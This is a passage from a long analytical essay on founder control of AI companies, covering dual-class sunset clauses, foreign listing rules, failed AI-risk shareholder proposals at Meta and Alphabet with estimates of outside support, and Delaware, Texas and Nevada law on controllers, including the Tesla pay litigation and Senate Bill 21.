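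Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, had argued for time limits that February in a speech called *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. He objected that permanent control requires investors to trust a founder's children and grandchildren as well as the founder. His office compared companies that had listed with a sunset clause to those that had listed without one. Their valuations were similar soon after listing, but after seven years or more, those with perpetual dual-class stock traded at a significant discount. Valuations also rose at the few companies that later gave up the structure.

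Jackson's comparison has a selection problem. Founders who accept a time limit may be more confident or more willing to listen to shareholders, and either quality could raise the company's value later. Together with Cremers and colleagues' life-cycle study, the comparison is much stronger evidence that extra votes become less valuable as a company ages than it is for any particular deadline.

In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued that no single time limit suits every company. They were also concerned about what a controller would do as the deadline approached. A founder with a year of control left may take the company private, or sell it early while the votes still give the founder bargaining power. The founder may also drop projects that will look bad at the deadline but pay off later, which brings back the short-term pressure that dual-class stock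 was supposed to remove. Fisch and Solomon preferred clauses triggered by events, such as the founder's departure or a fall in the founder's stake.

The possibility of an extension changes these incentives without removing them. A founder with a good record could expect to win the vote and would have a reason to treat outside shareholders well beforehand, but might also do whatever raised the share price in year six. Event-based clauses avoid that deadline, but they allow a healthy founder who keeps enough stock and never leaves to stay in control for decades.

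Under the Council's proposed seven-year limit, the extra votes held by Google's founders would have come up for renewal in 2011, the year before the company proposed non-voting shares. Zuckerberg's would have come up in 2019, before Facebook's largest losses on virtual reality. Facebook's outside shareholders had heavily opposed the 2016 share plan, but they might still have renewed his votes because the company was so profitable.

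A time limit on super-voting shares is a problem for a founder who says the votes protect a mission, because the investors whose preferences the votes were meant to resist decide whether to extend them. If a laboratory had spent seven years holding back profitable products for safety reasons, investors would probably be less willing to extend its founder's votes than if it had released them.

### Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the European Union

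Some foreign regulators have put the limits into law or listing rules. Hong Kong's exchange refused unequal votes for many years, and lost the Chinese internet company Alibaba to New York in 2014. It reversed its position in 2018, but with conditions that American exchanges do not impose:

- Only individual directors can have extra votes, with at most ten votes per share.
- These directors must together own at least 10% of the equity when the company lists.
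- A director's extra votes end on death, incapacity, departure from the board or transfer of the shares.
- Every share has one vote on certain matters, including changes to the company's constitution and the election of independent directors.

The last condition would have mattered at Meta, where Zuckerberg's companies approved a new non-voting class of shares by themselves. With one vote per share, he would have had about 13% of the vote and needed many outside shareholders to agree.

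The United Kingdom has instead loosened its rules. In 2021 it opened its premium listing category to dual-class companies, with a maximum of twenty votes per share and a five-year time limit. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, replaced these rules in July 2024. Founders and other individuals no longer face a time limit or a maximum number of votes. Institutions that invested before the listing can have extra votes for ten years. The time limit now applies to funds but not founders, which is roughly the opposite of what Jackson's concern about founding families would suggest.

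The European Union left multiple-vote shares to national law until it adopted Directive 2024/2810, which member states had to put into effect by 5 December 2026. Member states must let companies adopt these shares before a first listing on a multilateral trading facility, a type of market that many smaller companies use. Shareholders must approve the structure by a qualified majority. Each country must also either limit the ratio of votes between classes or restrict how the extra votes count in major decisions, but sunset clauses are optional.

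The directive does not require countries to allow such shares on their main regulated markets, where a large AI company would be more likely to list, but national law can allow them there. Germany has permitted them since December 2023, with up to ten votes per share. The extra votes end when the holder transfers the shares or ten years after the listing, whichever comes first. Shareholders can agree to extend the ten-year limit by up to another ten years.

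## AI-risk proposals that outside shareholders could not carry at Meta and Alphabet

Shareholders who dislike how a company handles AI can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 sets out when a company must print such a proposal in its proxy statement and include it on the ballot (Ising, Mueller et al., 2026, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*). Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes, though companies can feel pressure to act (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

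Between 2024 and 2026, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals about AI misinformation, training data, chatbots, human rights and board oversight. Every proposal failed, and none could have passed without the founders' support. In May 2026, Meta's shareholders cast about 4.95 billion votes for or against a typical proposal, of which Mark Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion. Even if all the other votes had been in favour, support would have reached only 31%. At Alphabet, the maximum was about 40%. Alphabet also requires a majority of the voting power represented at the meeting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

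### Estimating outside support

Neither company publishes results by share class, so analysts have to estimate how outside shareholders voted. If insiders cast a share *v* of the votes and all oppose a proposal, then:

outside support = total support / (1 − *v*)

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 503,719,383 votes for a proposal on AI data and 4,446,931,952 against, or 10.17% support. The newsletter analysis *Meta AGM Results* puts Zuckerberg's votes at 3,418,879,127, or 69.06% of those cast. Outside shareholders cast the other 30.94%, and dividing 10.17% by that share gives outside support of 32.9%.

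The 32.9% estimate of outside support assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal. He probably cast them all, because Meta counted almost exactly that many Class B votes at the meeting. If he had cast fewer, outside support would be lower than the estimate. The estimate also excludes outside shareholders who didn't vote, and it counts employees as outsiders. Meta pays employees in voting stock, and if they side with management more than other shareholders do, support among independent investors is higher than 32.9%.

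At Alphabet, estimates of outside support depend heavily on who counts as an insider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every ten-vote share opposed the shareholder proposals, and so estimates 96% outside support for equal voting rights. Larry Page and Sergey Brin do not own all of those shares, however, and removing only their votes gives about 79%.

### What shareholders asked for

Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, filed the 2024 misinformation proposals with the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō. The three organisations asked each company to report annually on the risks that AI-generated misinformation posed to its business and to the public, and on its plans to reduce the harm.

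Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support among outside shareholders at 56.3% at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. The Meta proposal is the only AI proposal discussed here that seems to have won a majority of outside votes. The 56.3% figure comes from the proposal's own filers, but the majority would hold even if the figure were somewhat too high. If insiders cast 69% of the votes, as in 2026, the figure implies total support of about 17%. With that total, outside support would fall below half only if insiders actually cast about 65% of the votes or less.

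The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed proposals at Alphabet in 2025 and 2026 and at Meta in 2026 asking for annual reports on the risks of using data unethically or improperly to develop AI. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* shows the same request on Meta's 2025 ballot.

Two other investors filed AI proposals at Alphabet in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). Inspire Investing was concerned about discrimination by generative AI, and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) was concerned about the effect of AI-driven advertising on human rights. In 2026 SHARE, on behalf of a Canadian church pension plan, asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of what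 more Alphabet could do about AI-generated falsehoods.

The table gives votes in millions from the companies' Form 8-K filings, including Alphabet's for 2024 and 2025 and Meta's for 2025. The last column excludes the votes that Zuckerberg held at Meta, or Page and Brin held at Alphabet, in 2026. Their holdings may have differed slightly in earlier years.

| Meeting | Subject | For | Against | Total support | Estimated outside support |
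| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet 2024 | Generative AI misinformation | 2,222.5 | 10,395.8 | 17.6% | 43% |
| Alphabet 2024 | Human rights and AI-driven advertising | 2,342.3 | 10,275.9 | 18.6% | 46% |
| Alphabet 2024 | AI principles and board oversight | 934.9 | 11,693.3 | 7.4% | 18% |
| Alphabet 2024 | Children's online safety | 1,788.6 | 10,768.2 | 14.2% | 35% |
| Meta 2025 | AI data | 493.9 | 4,481.0 | 9.9% | 32% |
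| Meta 2025 | Child safety | 669.3 | 4,314.0 | 13.4% | 43% |
| Meta 2025 | Deepfakes in child exploitation | 321.2 | 4,655.7 | 6.5% | 21% |
| Alphabet 2025 | AI data | 1,540.8 | 10,905.3 | 12.4% | 31% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights and AI-driven advertising | 1,783.6 | 10,696.1 | 14.3% | 36% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Discrimination by generative AI | 57.1 | 12,419.4 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights in conflict areas | 562.1 | 11,908.9 | 4.5% | 11% |
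| Alphabet 2025 | Children's online safety | 1,162.4 | 11,318.1 | 9.3% | 23% |
| Meta 2026 | AI data | 503.7 | 4,446.9 | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta 2026 | Human rights due diligence | 205.9 | 4,728.1 | 4.2% | 14% |
| Meta 2026 | Child safety in executive pay | 169.2 | 4,777.0 | 3.4% | 11% |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI data | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.3% | 31% |
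| Alphabet 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 24% |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI oversight by the audit committee | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 10% |

None of these proposals dealt directly with military AI. The closest was the 2025 request for a report on how Alphabet checks for human rights risks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas.

Outside shareholders supported some proposals much more than others. At Meta, about 43% of them supported a report on child safety in 2025, but only 11% supported a 2026 proposal for a report on tying executive pay to child safety. Support for the data proposal hardly changed at either company. At Alphabet, outside support for misinformation proposals fell from about 43% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, although the later proposal had a different filer and made a different request.

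### One share, one vote

Proposals to end unequal voting did far better. At Alphabet, a church-linked investor and an asset manager's pension plan asked the board to adopt one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The board answered that the existing structure gave it strategic flexibility. Total support was 30.8% in 2023, 31.3% in 2024, 30.7% in 2025 and 31.1% in 2026. Open MIC estimated outside support at 81% in 2024. Total support barely changed after that, so the 96% estimate of outside support for 2026 reflects a different method, not a surge in opposition to the founders.

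Similar proposals at Meta received 25.8% of all votes in 2025 and 26.5% in 2026, or an estimated 82% and 85% of outside votes. Publishing results by share class would make most of these estimates unnecessary, but a proposal for Meta to do so failed in 2026 with about 65% of outside votes in favour.

The founders' votes decided all of these proposals. Even if a proposal had passed without those votes, it would only have been advice to the board, and the founders could still have blocked the charter change needed to carry it out.

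### AI proposals at companies without a controller

AI proposals also fail where no founder controls the vote. In 2024 funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, filed similar proposals on the use of AI at Apple and Netflix. They received 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal on AI oversight that year, a meeting summary by the brokerage platform Moomoo shows.

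These results are similar to outside support for the more popular AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet. So weak outside support is enough to explain most of the defeats, though probably not Meta's 2024 misinformation vote. The comparison is rough because the companies' shareholders and the proposed actions differed. Some outside shareholders may also not vote when they know they can't win.

Founder control still makes a defeated proposal look less popular. Governance experts widely regard a result like Netflix's as significant. With the same outside support at Meta, the published result would have been about 13%, which a board could dismiss much more easily.

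### The boards' answers and what changed afterwards

Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026, and on AI it mostly argued that the company was already doing enough. In reply to Vancity, it cited its AI Principles, a watermarking tool and more than 350 exercises in 2025 that tried to provoke bad behaviour from its systems. On data, it described a system for tracking the sources of training data and a way for web publishers to opt out. These are real safeguards, but Vancity wanted someone outside the company to judge whether such measures were sufficient. Alphabet also said it works with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, but this only partly meets Vancity's concern.

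In 2024, the law firm Wachtell Lipton raised a different objection to proposals for AI committees. It warned that such committees would make particular directors publicly and individually accountable for failures of AI oversight, which is presumably what the proposals' supporters want.

There is little evidence that the defeated AI proposals changed either company's conduct. The best candidate for such a change is the Risk and Compliance Committee that Alphabet's board set up in October 2025, sixteen months after the first vote on AI oversight, but a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust compliance is a much more likely cause. Alphabet had already agreed to create such a committee when it settled that lawsuit in 2025. The board cited the committee when it opposed SHARE's proposal in 2026.

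Shareholder proposals have had more effect at other companies. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026), a shareholder-rights campaigner, cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% abnormal share return. He also notes that proxy access, which lets some shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot, spread from 6 companies to about 800. Both examples concern governance rather than AI, and they are a poor guide to companies where a proposal can't pass without the founder's support.

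Shareholders of an ordinary company can respond to an ignored proposal by voting against directors. Meta's outside shareholders cannot defeat a director this way. John Elkann, a director who had missed more meetings than most of his colleagues, won re-election in 2026 with only an estimated 44.6% of outside votes.

### A narrower right to file

A founder's votes can also keep a proposal off future ballots. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a repeat proposal if its most recent support was below 5% when shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, 15% when they have voted twice, or 25% when they have voted three or more times. The founder's votes count toward the total, so a proposal at Meta needs about 16%, 48% or 81% of outside votes to reach these thresholds. In 2026, Meta's equal-voting proposal cleared the 25% threshold by only 1.5 percentage points, despite outside support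 of about 85%.

Shareholders at each company have now voted twice on the AI data proposal, and it received less than 15% of the vote each time, so both companies could exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return at Alphabet, but that conclusion depends on applying the 15% threshold after three votes instead of two.

Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not object. The staff stopped answering most such requests in November 2025 and stopped altogether on 14 August 2026 (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). Shareholders who think their proposal was wrongly excluded now have to sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month,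 compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. It argued that the rule exceeds its authority, much as the federal appeals court said in 1990 of its voting-rights rule. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also complained of a "tyranny of the minority". According to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, he said that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in the latest season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. At Meta and Alphabet, failure to win a majority is a poor measure of a proposal's merit, because outside shareholders do not have enough votes to produce one. Public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could make a final decision before the 2027 meetings.

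No state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. If the federal requirement were abolished, a founder-controlled company would no longer have to print its shareholders' criticism, though the same side would still win the votes. Publishing a proposal usually leads to a public answer from the board and a count of the votes in favor.

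Shareholders might still raise proposals in person, but most vote by proxy before the meeting. The SEC also wants to let managers cast those proxy votes on more of the proposals left off the ballot, unless a shareholder opts out (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). For example, at Alphabet's 2025 meeting, a proposal that was not in the proxy statement, about preloading AI apps on Android phones, received 342 votes in favour and 12,515,614,679 against.

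Texas has gone further by letting many listed companies incorporated there, since 2025, accept proposals only from shareholders who have owned at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. Those shareholders must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. If a founder has more than a third of the votes, shareholders cannot reach 67% without soliciting the founder.

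## Delaware's law on controllers and the move to Texas

A founder with most of the votes cannot lose an election or a shareholder proposal, so shareholders who think the founder is taking money from the company have to sue. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, they usually sue in the state's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide business cases without juries. In January 2024 that court cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay award, which was worth up to $55.8 billion. Musk then moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, and in March 2025 Delaware's legislature rewrote its law on controllers, largely in their favour.

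### Why a controller's deals get special scrutiny

Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes and 15% of the equity in an AI company, and also owns all of a robotics start-up worth $6 billion. The founder wants the AI company to buy the start-up for $10 billion in cash. The founder would gain $4 billion from the overpayment as the seller and lose $600 million of it as a shareholder, while the other shareholders would lose $3.4 billion. The directors ought to refuse, but the founder has enough votes to replace them.

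Delaware law imposes fiduciary duties on controllers. *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024) explains that someone who displaces the board's power should also take on its obligations. How closely a judge examines a deal depends on which test applies.

Under the business judgment rule, the judge presumes that the directors acted loyally and with care, and does not ask whether they got a good price. Suits under this rule usually end before shareholders can question witnesses or read internal emails. Under entire fairness, the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. An intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, applies mainly to takeover defences and sales of whole companies.

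Defendants can win under the entire fairness standard. Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company, in 2016, when Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder. After a trial, the judge found that the deal was entirely fair, even assuming Musk controlled Tesla. But trials are slow and expensive, so controllers want to avoid them.

A controller can use two protections for a deal, a special committee and a vote in which a majority of the other shareholders must approve it. Under a 1994 ruling, *Kahn v. Lynch*, a controller who used either one properly still faced entire fairness, but the burden shifted to the shareholders who sued to prove that the deal was unfair.

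In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court gave controllers a greater legal benefit for using both protections together. The case, known as MFW, arose when the financier Ronald Perelman's company bought the shares in M&F Worldwide that it did not already own. The court applied the business judgment rule because Perelman's company had accepted both protections from the start. A controller had to commit to them before negotiating over price, since otherwise it could offer the shareholder vote in exchange for a lower price.

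MFW involved a buyout of all the public shareholders, and lawyers disagreed over whether other deals also needed both protections. In April 2024 the court held in *Match Group* that they did whenever a controller received a benefit that other shareholders did not share. It also required every member of the committee to be independent; one of the three members in that case had been a senior executive of the controlling company. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) lists *Match Group* among the decisions that had unsettled Delaware companies.

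### Musk's 2018 pay award

Tesla's shares carry one vote each, and Musk owned 21.9% of them in January 2018, when the board awarded him stock options in twelve parts, each covering 1% of Tesla's stock. To earn each part, he had to get Tesla's market value past another threshold and meet a target for revenue or adjusted earnings. The market value thresholds rose from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion. The award was about 250 times the size of the median plan at comparable companies. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued that June.

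The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, first had to decide whether Musk, with about a fifth of the votes, was a controller. She calculated that he could win an ordinary vote with the support of roughly a third of the other shares. That gave him influence, but she relied more on his position inside the company, where he was chief executive, chairman and, by reputation, founder. He hired and fired senior staff, and Tesla warned investors that it depended on him.

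McCormick borrowed the term "Superstar CEO" from legal scholars to describe a chief executive whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable. Directors who believe this hesitate to refuse a request if doing so might drive the chief executive away, which gives the controller power over them whether or not the belief is correct.

The people bargaining for Tesla were also close to Musk. Antonio Gracias, a member of the pay committee, had more than $1 billion invested in Musk's companies and went on holiday with Musk's family. Todd Maron, Tesla's top lawyer and Musk's former divorce lawyer, carried messages between Musk and the committee. Musk proposed the size of the award in an April 2017 phone call, and nobody made a counter-offer. When he lowered his request later that year, he described it as "me negotiating against myself". The directors worried that his other companies distracted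 him, but never asked him to commit a set amount of time to Tesla.

McCormick concluded that Musk had controlled this transaction, without deciding whether he controlled Tesla in general. The defendants could still have shifted the burden of proof if the shareholders who approved the award had been properly informed. Of the votes cast by holders other than Musk and his brother, 73% had favoured the award. McCormick ruled that the shareholders had not been properly informed, because the proxy statement had called the pay committee's members independent and left out the April phone call. The defendants therefore had to prove that the award was fair.

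The defendants argued that Tesla had given Musk about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. McCormick answered that his existing shares already gave him an enormous reason to pursue that growth. His 21.9% stake would gain about $131 billion from it, before any dilution. The board had never asked whether Tesla needed the award to keep him. McCormick was also not convinced that the targets were as hard as Tesla had said. Seven weeks after the vote, Tesla disclosed that it considered three of the operating targets more than 70% likely to be met.

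In 2017, though, many investors doubted that Tesla could mass-produce its new car, and about a fifth of its stock was sold short, meaning that traders were betting its price would fall. Musk had earned all the options by January 2023. Shareholders who voted for the award got the growth they had hoped for, and the dispute was over whether Tesla could have achieved it while paying Musk less.

Musk saw his pay as a way to finance the colonisation of Mars, partly to save humanity from the risk that AI would wipe it out. McCormick accepted that he sincerely believed this, but his sincerity did not help the defendants, who had to show that the award was fair to Tesla. A founder's private mission can be quite different from the company's, and Tesla's was the move to sustainable energy.

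### Two rulings on the remedy

McCormick ordered rescission, which cancels a bargain and puts both sides back where they started. Tesla then sent its shareholders her full opinion and asked them to approve the award again. A majority of the disinterested shares voted in favour in June 2024. She refused to change her ruling because no Delaware court had ever let a vote held after a trial overturn the judgment. She also found the new proxy statement misleading.

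The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) says the justices had "varying views on the liability determination" and so decided only the remedy. They did not rule on the finding that Musk was a controller or on whether the second vote had cured the award.

The justices held that rescission was wrong because Musk had worked for six years and met the targets, and no court could give him that time back. They did not count the gains on his older shares as payment for this work. McCormick had faulted the defendants for not suggesting a smaller, fair award, but the justices said that Tornetta had to justify the remedy, and he had asked only for rescission. Tornetta received $1 in damages. His lawyers' fee fell from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of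 CEO Compensation Package* (2025).

The ruling is narrower than the size of the restored award suggests. The court distinguished rescission, which requires restoring everyone's earlier position, from disgorgement, which requires only that a disloyal fiduciary give up a gain. Tornetta had not asked for disgorgement, but future plaintiffs presumably will. Even so, a controller who has already done the work now has a good argument for keeping the pay.

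### Moving a company to another state

Musk attacked Delaware within hours of McCormick's January 2024 ruling, and soon announced that Tesla would vote on reincorporating in Texas. The board formed a special committee of two directors, one of whom left over concerns about his independence. The remaining member, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, recommended the move after eight weeks, on condition that holders of a majority of the shares unconnected with Musk approved it, which they did in June 2024. Tornetta's lawyers feared that Tesla would use the move to escape the judgment, but Tesla told the court that its existing liabilities would not change, and Delaware's judges finished the case.

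Tesla's outside shareholders could have stopped its move to Texas, but those at TripAdvisor, a travel website, could not stop a move to Nevada. TripAdvisor's board and a shareholder with more than half of the votes approved the move, although the other shareholders voted overwhelmingly against it, according to Morris James (2025). The directors had seen presentations explaining that shareholders would find it harder to sue directors and controllers in Nevada.

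Some of those shareholders sued to challenge the move. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery applied entire fairness because protection from lawsuits was a benefit to the controller that the other shareholders did not share, as *Delaware Departures* (2025) recounts. A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* explains that the protection was too hypothetical to count, since nobody had alleged that TripAdvisor was escaping an existing or threatened suit. A move that did so could still trigger entire fairness.

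The distinction makes sense for companies that move for ordinary reasons, because almost any change of law might help somebody in a future dispute. But it lets a well-advised controller move first and propose a questionable deal later. A founder with a voting majority and a friendly board can do this without any outside shareholder's consent.

### Senate Bill 21

Delaware earns a good deal of money from fees companies pay to be incorporated there. Potter Anderson, the law firm that later defended Senate Bill 21 for the state, says officials wanted to protect this revenue and worried that companies would leave. The governor signed the bill on 25 March 2025.

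The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) defines a controlling shareholder as someone who holds a majority of the votes, has the right to choose a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to match a majority holder's power. Musk, with 21.9% of Tesla's votes, would not have met this definition. Because he was an officer and director, Tesla would still have needed approval from disinterested directors or an informed shareholder vote, unless it could prove that the award was fair.

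Most dual-class founders remain controllers under this definition. With ten-vote shares, a founder reaches a third of the votes with 1/21 of the equity, or about 4.8%. Zuckerberg is well above that level. Neither of Google's founders alone has a third of Alphabet's votes, so to treat them as controllers, a shareholder would have to show that an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding" made them a control group.

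The law creates safe harbours, which are procedures that protect a controller's deals from claims of disloyalty. For ordinary deals, approval by either a special committee or a vote of the disinterested shareholders is now enough. The committee must have at least two members, know the material facts, and have the power to negotiate and reject the deal. A majority of its disinterested members must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. A controller who wants to take the company private still needs both approvals, or must be able to show that the deal is fair.

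The law also makes a committee harder to challenge. If the board of a listed company decides that a director is independent under stock-exchange rules, including from the controller, a court must presume that the director is disinterested. Shareholders can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Showing that the controller nominated or elected the director is not enough by itself.

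Another clause removes controllers' liability for damages when they have been careless but not disloyal. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) points out that controllers get this protection automatically, whereas directors get similar protection only if the company's charter provides it. Before the change, controllers owed a duty of care much like a director's.

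Courts can still review and block devices meant to prevent a change of control or of the board's membership. That exception might help shareholders who are challenging a plan to preserve a founder's votes, such as those in Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Shareholders can also still sue people who knowingly help directors breach their duties.

### What shareholders can read before they sue

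A shareholder who suspects a bad deal can ask to inspect the company's records before suing. Senate Bill 21 limits inspection mostly to formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, papers given to the board, recent financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. The request must describe the documents with reasonable precision, and those documents must relate specifically to the shareholder's purpose.

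If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce an equivalent record. For anything else, such as emails, the shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential, which is hard to do without knowing what they contain.

Much of the damaging evidence in the Tesla case came from emails and testimony. The new law still lets shareholders obtain such evidence once a suit is under way. But they now need stronger facts to challenge a director's independence and have fewer documents in which to find them, so a judge may dismiss the suit before they can obtain that evidence.

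### The same deal before and after the law

Before Senate Bill 21, the founder selling the robotics start-up could get the benefit of the business judgment rule only by accepting two protections before discussing a price. A committee of independent directors would negotiate the deal, and a majority of the other shareholders would then have to approve it. If those shareholders thought $10 billion was too much, they could stop the deal even though the founder held 60% of the votes.

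The founder can now skip the vote. The board appoints three directors it considers disinterested, and two of them approve the purchase. If the third turns out to be the founder's close friend, the deal probably keeps its protection, because a majority of the disinterested members approved it. Under *Match Group*, one compromised member was enough for a deal to lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

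| Protection the founder uses | After *Match Group*, before Senate Bill 21 | Under Senate Bill 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Defendants must prove the deal fair | The same |
| Committee only | Entire fairness, but the shareholders must prove the deal unfair | Protected |
| Shareholder vote only | Entire fairness, but the shareholders must prove the deal unfair | Protected |
| Both | Business judgment, if the founder accepted both before price talks | Protected |

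The table applies only if each protection works properly. A committee that acts in bad faith, or a vote based on misleading information, protects no one. The founder could choose the vote instead of the committee, which would require only a majority of the disinterested votes cast. In practice, a founder who expects resistance from investors will choose the committee.

Opponents called the law unconstitutional, and Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged it in court. Delaware's constitution protects the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, which means granting fair remedies where strict legal rules fall short. The case raised the questions of whether the safe harbours took away that power and whether the legislature could end claims over past deals. The law applies to past transactions unless a suit was pending, or a shareholder had asked for records, by 17 February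 2025.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as constitutional on 27 February 2026. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the justices found that the legislature had legitimately changed the rules for reviewing such deals without taking away the court's jurisdiction. They also allowed the law to apply to past transactions.

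### Texas, Nevada and the companies that chose them

Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in May 2025. Shareholders who sue directors or officers of a listed company for breach of duty must now generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The law also limits shareholders' access to emails and text messages.

The most distinctive provision of Texas's law lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days, when a stake of that size was worth more than $30 billion. Richard Tornetta, who challenged Elon Musk's Tesla pay package in Delaware, owned nine shares, far below that threshold. Under a 2021 Delaware ruling, complaints about excessive pay and diluted votes belong to the company, not to individual shareholders. If Texas courts take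 the same view, the threshold will apply to many of the complaints shareholders are likely to have about a founder.

Nevada sets no such minimum for lawsuits, but makes them hard to win. To recover damages from a director or officer, shareholders must generally prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In 2021, Nevada's Supreme Court refused to add a fairness test like Delaware's. Since 2025, a Nevada controller has owed the other shareholders little more than a duty not to pressure directors or officers into breaching their own duties. In practice, a founder with a cooperative board can keep small shareholders from suing in Texas, while in Nevada those shareholders can sue but have a much weaker claim.

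Musk's rocket company SpaceX moved to Texas in February 2024, and his brain-implant company Neuralink went to Nevada. *Elon Musk's $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court* (O'Kane, 2025) credits Tesla's move with prompting others. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase chose Texas in late 2025. Dropbox, the games platform Roblox and the advertising-technology company The Trade Desk, all of which have founders with extra votes, chose Nevada. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also chose Nevada and encouraged start-ups to consider leaving Delaware.

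News reports in early 2025 said Meta was considering a move to Texas, but it was still a Delaware company when shareholders sued over its non-voting shares in October 2026. Alphabet has also stayed in Delaware. Senate Bill 21 may have helped keep both companies there, though large companies also have other reasons to stay, such as a century of precedents that their lawyers know well.

### Predictable law and the loss of a check

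Supporters of the new laws want founders and boards to know in advance which procedures will protect a deal. The Tesla litigation is their best example. Musk accepted ambitious terms, shareholders approved them twice, and he still spent years unsure whether he would be paid. A shareholder with nine shares brought the case, and at one point his lawyers were due $345 million. *In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action* (2025), by the Washington Legal Foundation, which backed Tesla's side in court, argues that ignoring such shareholder votes invites wasteful litigation and undermines shareholder democracy.

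This argument is much stronger for a company like Tesla in 2018 than for one whose founder has most of the votes. Tesla's outside shareholders had 78% of the votes and could have rejected the award. Senate Bill 21 lets a dual-class founder proceed without asking outside shareholders. Respect for shareholder democracy seems to favour keeping the separate vote that *Match Group* required.

Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted* (2026) predicts that the law will push investors from lawsuits towards other methods, including proxy contests, in which they campaign to elect their own directors. At Meta or Alphabet, the founders' votes would defeat any candidate they nominated. Investors can sell their shares or pay less for new ones, but neither recovers money that a controller has already taken.

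The new law changes little about most decisions on strategy or product safety, because judges already deferred to boards on them. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware judge also declined to make Meta's directors protect shareholders' investments in other companies. The new law does weaken the protection against self-dealing. That protection matters to a company's mission because a founder can use pay, loans or purchases of private companies to move money towards a different mission.

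States also compete for incorporations, and the controller usually decides where a controlled company incorporates. A state that depends on incorporation fees therefore has a reason to favour controllers over other shareholders. Investors could in theory discourage this by paying less for stock in companies incorporated in lenient states, but that does not help those who have already bought.

Delaware's judges still look behind a committee's approval, as they did in the Cloudflare case a year and a half after Senate Bill 21.

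## Musk's companies: Tesla, xAI and SpaceX

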